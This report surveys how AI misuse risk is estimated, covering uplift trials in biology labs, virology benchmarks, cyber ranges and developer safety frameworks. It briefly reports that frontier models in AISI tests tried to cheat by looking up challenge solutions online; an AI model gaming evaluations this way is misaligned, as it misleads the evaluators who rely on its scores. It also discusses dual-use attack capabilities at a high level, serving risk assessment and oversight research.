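# Estimating How Often AI Is Actually Misused: From Capability Tests to Real-World Frequency

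## From what a model can do to what attackers do with it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example to prepare a biological attack, break into a computer network or defraud people. The companies that build the most capable models, and the government institutes that examine them, test new models for their ability to help with such acts. These tests are called capability evaluations. One kind, the benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. In another, the red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. A third, the uplift trial, compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. Realized misuse, a separate quantity, is the harmful use of AI that actually takes place, counted as attempts, successful attacks or losses over a period.

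Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examines how to get from capability test results to the frequency of attacks. Suppose that, with a model's help, the share of science graduates who could complete a dangerous laboratory task rises by 10 percentage points. The number of additional attacks would depend on how many such graduates want to hurt people, how many of those would act, and what else would stop them. The test doesn't measure any of these factors, so Righetti's report for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses historical cases and expert judgement to fill the gaps for biology. The same gaps exist for hacking and fraud.

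### The basic terms

Suppose a shop starts selling a lock-picking kit. The kit's capability is the number of locks it can open in a workshop, while its realized misuse is the number of break-ins, attempted or completed, in which burglars use it.

A threat actor is a person or group who might carry out an attack, described by skill, resources and intent. Examples from burglary include a teenager who tries door handles and a crew with a van and a buyer for stolen goods. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists six attributes that evaluators should specify before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang says evaluators often leave these assumptions unstated. They matter because the same tool may help the teenager a great deal and the crew not at all.

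The base rate is how often a kind of attack or attempt occurs in a given population and period, before accounting for AI. In the burglary example, it is the number of burglaries a year before the kit went on sale.

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's performance due to AI, compared with the same attacker using other available tools. For the teenager, it is the number of extra locks he or she can open with the kit, compared with a screwdriver and some online videos. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means AI gave no help. Ratios can give a very different impression from percentage points. Rises from 1% to 11% and from 60% to 70% are both 10 percentage points, but the first is a ratio of 11 and the second a ratio of about 1.2. If people have no chance of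 success without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues say such cases need the closest scrutiny.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. For example, a lock-picking kit adds little marginal risk, however ingenious it is, if a nearby shop has sold crowbars for years and a crowbar opens the same doors.

A bottleneck is a step that most would-be attackers fail, so help with other steps changes little. Suppose half of the town's amateur burglars get through the lock, but only 2 in 100 of those get past the alarm and the dog, so one attempt in 100 succeeds. A kit that opened every lock would double the success rate, but 98 attempts in 100 would still fail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a ladder. AI supplies some of the rungs, but to reach the top the actor must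 already have the others, such as materials, money or access.

### The formula and the evidence behind it

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a misuse risk into four factors. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, and the approach follows long practice in other industries. In its simplest form:

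harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

This kind of calculation is called a risk model. If the town has 50 burglars who each make 4 attempts a year, a quarter of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2,000, the baseline loss is $100,000 a year. Murray and colleagues estimate every factor first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then again for attackers who have it, and the difference between the two resulting losses is the marginal risk.

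| Factor | Main evidence | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Historical cases, expert judgement about intent | Draws in people who lacked the skill |
| Attempts per actor | Base rates, incident reports | Makes each attempt faster or cheaper |
| Chance of success | Past success rates, benchmarks, red-team exercises, uplift trials | Helps with steps that attackers used to fail |
| Harm per success | Records of past losses or casualties | Raises the damage, for example the size of a ransom |

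Capability evaluations sit almost entirely in the third row. The reason is simple: evaluators recruit the participants and set them the task, so the attempt is a given. Nobody in the trial had to decide to become an attacker. A little algebra shows what is missing:

extra successes = old attempts × rise in success rate + extra attempts × new success rate

If the kit raises the burglars' success rate from 25% to 35%, the same 10-point increase as in the question about graduates, then 200 attempts a year will produce 20 more burglaries. If the kit also prompts 40 extra attempts, 35% of those will succeed, adding another 14. A lock-opening test can estimate the 10-point increase and perhaps the 35% success rate, but not the 200 existing attempts or the 40 extra ones. In a village with two attempts a year and no extra attempts prompted by the kit, the same test result would mean one more burglary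 every five years.

Even the third factor is usually only partly covered. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't test whether anyone could act on it, and that red-team reports rarely include a comparison group using ordinary tools. A successful real-world attack also requires a series of steps. CSIS gives a biological example. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet, but a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Using the protocol result in the formula as the chance of a successful attack would therefore be badly misleading.

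Murray and colleagues connect benchmarks to the other factors through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements and their uncertainty from experts. An expert is told that a model can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and then estimates, for example, how many groups would attempt an attack with its help. The benchmark score is measured, but the step from the score to the number of groups is opinion, so the final dollar figure depends partly on opinion too.

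Multiplying town-wide averages understates the total stolen if the most skilled burglars also try most often and steal the most. Murray and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each combination of actor, target and type of attack that they select. Wisakanto and colleagues use a coarser formula, published in 2025, that multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm then follows. A capability evaluation helps estimate the first of these probabilities.

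### AI used and AI decisive

Attempts, successes and losses can change independently. If fraudsters send ten times as many messages but email filters catch the extra ones, the number of victims may hardly change. One large theft can double a year's losses while adding only one success. A statement that AI-assisted attacks have risen means little unless it is clear which of the three has risen.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused an attack. Suppose the police find that burglars used the kit in 40 of the town's 100 burglaries. If 35 of those burglars would have got in with a crowbar and taken the same things, the kit was decisive in only five. Classifying an attack as "AI decisive" rather than just "AI used" therefore requires a judgment about what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe directly.

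AI can affect an attack in three ways. Without it, the person might never have tried, might have tried and failed, or might have succeeded but stolen less. Interviews with offenders could help estimate how often the first happens, and uplift trials could help with the second. Comparing losses from similar attacks with and without AI could help with the third, unless skilled criminals adopted AI first, in which case their skill could explain any larger losses. Each gives a different count, so a single "share of attacks caused by AI" depends on which of the three it includes.

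Estimates of the share of attacks that used AI can also be too low. An investigator who sees only the damage won't know what tools the attacker used, and the victim of a well-written scam email can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Yearly harm totals offer a partial check on risk models. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the totals do not change, analysts have good reason to review the model. A flat total is weaker evidence that AI has had little effect, because defenders improve too, and better defences can stop enough attacks to offset many new ones that only AI made possible. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues judged AI-specific incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and they built their estimates mainly on benchmarks.

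### Capability thresholds and official guidance

Most developers make their safety decisions without estimating how much misuse actually occurs. Zhang describes their published safety frameworks as sets of if-then commitments, in which the company applies specified safeguards if a model's capabilities cross a defined threshold. These safeguards can range from restricting access to withholding the model from the public. As of April 2026, nearly all of these frameworks set such thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for offensive hacking.

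Some thresholds do compare models with other tools. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI as committing to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Measuring this uplift is better than testing whether a model can supply dangerous facts, but it covers only the chance of success and leaves out how many novices would try.

Basing thresholds on capability is sensible because a developer can measure a capability before release, whereas the number of people who will try to abuse it is unknown and largely outside the developer's control. But such a threshold doesn't state how much harm the company is prepared to accept. US aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray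 and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found all of them below 25% on defining risk tolerances, often because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe". The scoring scheme adapts an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who also co-wrote the paper, so the scores measure distance from SaferAI's own ideal, though the lack of numerical tolerances is clear without them.

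Official guidance goes further. The main U.S. text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines misuse risk by both the probability and the magnitude of harm. It says developers should estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, compare the model with tools attackers already have, and consider how many malicious actors may exist and what motivates them. It also says they should compare their past predictions with the real-world effects of earlier models, which is the closest the document comes to testing the estimates. But the guidance is voluntary, and the January 2025 text is a second public draft. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until 15 March 2025. NIST does not appear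 to have published a final version.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more legal weight. Companies that sign its safety chapter undertake to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may give a percentage range and a sum in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must use tiers based on model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. The Code lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" as a possible source of risk but prescribes no way to count them. By contrast, its security provisions describe one outside attacker in detail, as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

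CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations are binding, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

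The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on an expert meeting, argued for quantitative risk tiers wherever modelling is possible, so that the public can see what risks a system poses "instead of simply whether a harmful capability exists". For risks that cannot be quantified, it recommended systematic qualitative modelling. The Code permits both approaches but requires neither, so a company can meet the estimation requirement with a one-word description of the risk.

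### Biology, hacking and fraud

How well analysts can estimate the formula's terms depends on the kind of attack. Almost no biological mass attacks have been observed, so estimates of actors and attempts rest on a few cases and a lot of judgement, although the lack of recent attacks does put an upper limit on the baseline. Biological attacks also require materials and laboratory work, so a written test only partly resembles a real one. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a test can be much closer to a real attack. Hacking attacks are also common, but they are under-reported because many victims never notice an intrusion or prefer to keep it quiet. Fraud reports run into the millions and give analysts totals and losses that the other two fields lack, but a victim's report seldom establishes whether the fraudster used AI, and almost never whether the fraud would have failed without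 it.

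## Tests and trials of AI help in biology

The newest AI models outscore every human expert on the best-known test of practical virology. In the largest public laboratory trial, however, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it. Other studies fall between these two kinds of test and have people plan an attack on paper or solve biology problems at a computer. Their results vary, partly because researchers tested different people with different models.

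### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. About two-thirds of the questions include an image. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. The questions cover methods with both legitimate and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three public benchmarks that AI companies most often use to assess biological risk.

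To get a question right, a respondent must select all the true statements and none of the false ones from a list of 4 to 10, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A random guess at a four-statement question is right about once in 16 tries. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas.

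By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of the virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts OpenAI's next flagship model, from June 2026, at about 54%. Some models that anyone can download have also reached expert level. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open model built for coding performed roughly as well as the experts on the 101 questions without images.

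AI companies could once cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model added little risk. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that this argument no longer works on most biology benchmarks. High scores are hard to interpret, though, because the person asking a VCT question has already chosen an experiment, carried it out and described the result in technical language, which a beginner may never manage to do. SecureBio's biologists, who also questioned GPT-5.6 Sol at length, concluded that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

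### Planning an attack on paper

A planning exercise is closer to a real attack than an exam is, because participants have to join many steps together. The first controlled exercises date from 2024. In one, RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.64). If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would be expected 64% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. The models dated from summer 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

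In OpenAI's exercise of January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions using either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

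Anthropic has since run trials with experts and newer models. In 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, part of the safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those without it, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. One critical mistake can make an attack fail, so a plan that scores nearly twice as high may be no more likely to work.

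The largest planning trial comes from Amazon. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, including 139 for biology. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. Each wrote a plan for a fictional lone attacker with $7,500 and a goal of at least 100 casualties. One group used a pre-release AI model and another used ordinary internet search. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. The experts who scored the plans did not know which involved AI.

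Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range, the rise was statistically significant, and it appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The radiological plans met this standard but the biological plans did not, and biology showed the least effect of the four fields. The more sceptical of the two expert panels put the average chance of mass casualties from an AI-assisted biological plan at 2.6%. The strict standard makes a false alarm less likely, but a model that helped only with writing plans from scratch would count as giving no material uplift.

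### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested whether beginners could use AI to solve hard biology problems on a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, with AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and most did a single long coding task with or without AI. The problems came from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants using AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers.

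AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks with an expert comparison.

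The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions, novices with AI scored 42.2% and the models alone 60.5%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so this result is weak evidence that people improved on the models' answers.

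One likely reason for the shortfall is that novices overruled good advice. Most of them (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score better. Copying the model's answer might have been the best strategy for many participants on a written test, but copying an answer isn't enough to carry out lab work such as cell culture.

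The study shows a large effect on answering questions, though its size is uncertain. All the data on the written benchmarks came from the ten people without science backgrounds, so those results depend heavily on how each of them worked. On one long virology task, the group without AI scored slightly higher than the group with it, 58.2% against 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone in that task the key paper, which removed much of the searching that AI might have helped with, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

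### The laboratory trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report on bioterrorism, is one of the paper's senior authors.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. A random draw put 76 of them in a group with ordinary internet access and 77 in a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before the draw, everyone received four hours of training in using AI.

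Participants then had eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction. Participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

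The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial gave no sign that AI improved completion (P = 0.759). But the ratio of the two success rates, 0.79, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

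The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each one:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

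None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). But this was one of many comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that randomization created. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

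Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers decided after seeing the data to pool the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a hypothetical new task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates suggest a modest benefit, but both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

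A smaller pilot had a result in the same direction, but it is weak evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still get at least three of the four successes by chance about a quarter of the time.

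The results after a second attempt are unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe one more success in each group, which would make the totals four and two, but they give the internet group's total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials should focus on how AI helps or fails at each step, because they will rarely be large enough to give a firm statistical answer.

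### How strong benchmark scores and a null trial can both be right

Part of the explanation is statistical power, the probability that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval just includes a rise of 10 percentage points, the size Righetti considers in the bioterrorism report.

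A larger trial might therefore have found a benefit, but probably not one as large as the benchmark scores suggest. Most of the remaining gap between benchmark and trial results probably comes from how beginners use AI. Benchmark questions come from experts who know which details matter, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can often help interpret a photograph of an experiment. But the people who used AI most did no better at cell culture than the others, so heavier use alone would not have closed the gap.

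The models also often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to choose the right ones. DNA assembly was a bottleneck, and more than four in five participants failed it. The AI group's biggest lead was in cell culture, which more than half of the internet group completed without AI.

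Physical skill also matters, including the tacit knowledge people normally pick up by watching others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The final study used a different model, which seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

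The laboratory trial also differs from a real attack, in ways that could skew its result in either direction. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It also simplified the DNA task and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. These choices made success easier. But participants could not ask anyone for help online and had only 156 hours, while a determined attacker could spend months learning to use AI well. According to the METR post, it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

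### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics argue that novices are the wrong group to study. People with scientific training can ask precise questions and spot errors, so they should benefit from a new model first. By the time novices succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Several past bioterrorism plots also involved trained scientists.

Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them. In the United States, people without a biology doctorate outnumber those with one by more than a thousand to one. A small rise in novices' success rate could therefore matter more than a large rise in experts', provided that similar shares of both groups want to cause harm. An expert who could already complete an attack would also gain less from AI, although it might make the work faster.

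The limited evidence on planning favours the critics. In OpenAI's 2024 exercise, the experts gained more than the students, though neither gain was significant. The experts Anthropic tested improved markedly, while the non-experts Amazon tested showed no material uplift in biology, but the two companies used different models and scoring rules. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says how much users benefit may depend on what they already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 5 of limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much it could speed up people with existing expertise.

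Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for experts. The METR post calls for pilot studies now and warns that they will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Experts also differ widely in ability. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. People between novice and expert should be studied too. A biology graduate with a year of laboratory work may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, and neither a novice trial nor a trial of senior virologists would show how much AI helps such a person.

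### Do results on old models still matter?

According to the METR post, four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants received some of them only near the end. Models have improved considerably since then, so a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

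Some of the findings will last longer. The 6.6% success rate without AI gives later trials a baseline. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do. The trial also showed that a model with a very high benchmark score may not help beginners much in practice. OpenAI's o3, which was available throughout, already outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT. A further rise in VCT scores therefore would not be enough to show that beginners now do better in the laboratory.

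Only a new trial can settle that, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet. The evidence on newer models comes from benchmarks and written plans, such as Anthropic's trial with Claude Mythos Preview. The lack of laboratory trials is due partly to cost and partly to time. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the METR post gives for LAB-Bench, but it took a team of four more than a year. The post proposes running such trials about every six months with several models at once, and using benchmarks to check new models in between. This would work only for models whose makers can tighten the safeguards after release, which they cannot do for models that people have already downloaded.

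### Do refusals distort the results?

AI models refuse some biology questions, which can make their scores misleading. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting refusals as wrong answers can understate a model's knowledge. Leaving them out can also skew the score, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the refused ones. GPT-5.5's 52.0% VCT score avoids both problems because the model refused none of the questions. On some other tasks, SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline and then give part of the answer anyway.

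Refusals may have lowered the results of RAND's 2024 exercise, which used the public versions of the models. They are less likely to explain the Active Site result because the filters were off, although training can still make a model refuse.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that safeguards were little obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty overcoming them. But that figure includes anyone who simply didn't mention difficulty in what they wrote, and AI models may refuse exam questions less often than open requests for help with a weapon. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a real attacker would meet a refusal.

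## Tests and trials of AI help in hacking and fraud

An AI model connected to a computer can carry out much of a hacking attack itself, so many hacking tests measure what the AI achieves alone. The best models now solve most of the standard tests, including simulated attacks on whole company networks, although nobody defends those networks. Fewer trials involve people, and their results depend heavily on the tools used. Chatbots from 2025 gave beginners no clear advantage, but in 2026 an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of actions) helped people with hacking experience get much further into a network. Fraud experiments measure whether people click a link or do as a stranger asks, not whether they lose money.

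### Capture-the-flag challenges and real software flaws

Most hacking benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, so scoring can be automatic. Cybench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 40 such challenges from professional-level competitions. BountyBench, from 2025, uses real software with flaws for which security researchers had earned cash rewards, and tests whether an AI can find, exploit and repair them. The rewards give each flaw a dollar value, but a criminal might earn far more or less from the same flaw. Risk modellers have used scores on both benchmarks to estimate attackers' chances of success.

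The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own set of challenges. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also ranks tasks by length, meaning how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that between late 2024 and February 2026, the length of the tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI can no longer use this set of challenges to measure how much better the next model is.

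Harder tests still show differences between the newest models. The security firm Irregular runs FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI applies that label if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its judgement on benchmarks and expert assessment. The label describes what Astra could do with the right tools and access.

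Some scores may be too high because models cheat. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every frontier model in a set of AISI tests tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was the most prone to searching the internet for solutions. Looking up the answer to a published challenge doesn't show that a model could break into a system nobody has written about.

### Cyber ranges

Even a difficult CTF challenge usually tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack involves many steps across many machines. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticised existing hacking tests as ad hoc and lacking a systematic analysis of the phases of an attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, similarly explained that CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI and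 represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI must work its way through.

The better known of AISI's two ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though an earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14. That paper tested seven models under the same limit on how much text they could process. GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. Raising the limit tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

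Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks are easier targets than many real ones. AISI notes that they have no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and that the tests don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and that its ability against well-defended ones is unknown.

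A live defender can make a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulated networks in which AI agents strengthen the systems, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Against these defenders, attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the scenario. Many real organisations have no comparable defence, so these networks do not represent a typical victim, but undefended networks do not either.

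Ranges also leave out the choice of target. The tester supplies a network known to be vulnerable, whereas a criminal has to find one. This could bias the results in either direction. Most networks a criminal tries may be harder to enter than the range, but someone who only wants money can ignore those and look for the weakest. A range attack also ends when the model controls the network. To make money, a criminal must still sell the stolen data, or persuade the victim to pay a ransom and then hide the proceeds.

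### People with and without AI

Few trials have compared people hacking with and without AI. The largest randomised one appears to be RAND's, commissioned by AISI and reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Its 157 participants, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had leading AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Having AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those tasks were unlikely to reveal a benefit.

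On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these speed differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions of an attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If they are right, AI could affect how many people attempt attacks as well as how often they succeed.

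Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas Active Site's biology trial used models with their filters switched off.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang term for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs, found that code from AI models gave novices a small but statistically significant advantage. In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight scenarios. Those who had the code completed 0.88 more steps on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). One extra step may change little in practice if a later step is the bottleneck.

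The largest effect comes from a trial of people who already knew something about hacking. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network. The agent was Claude Code, a coding tool, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers chose this model partly because it rarely refused authorised work.

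| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Participants who reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
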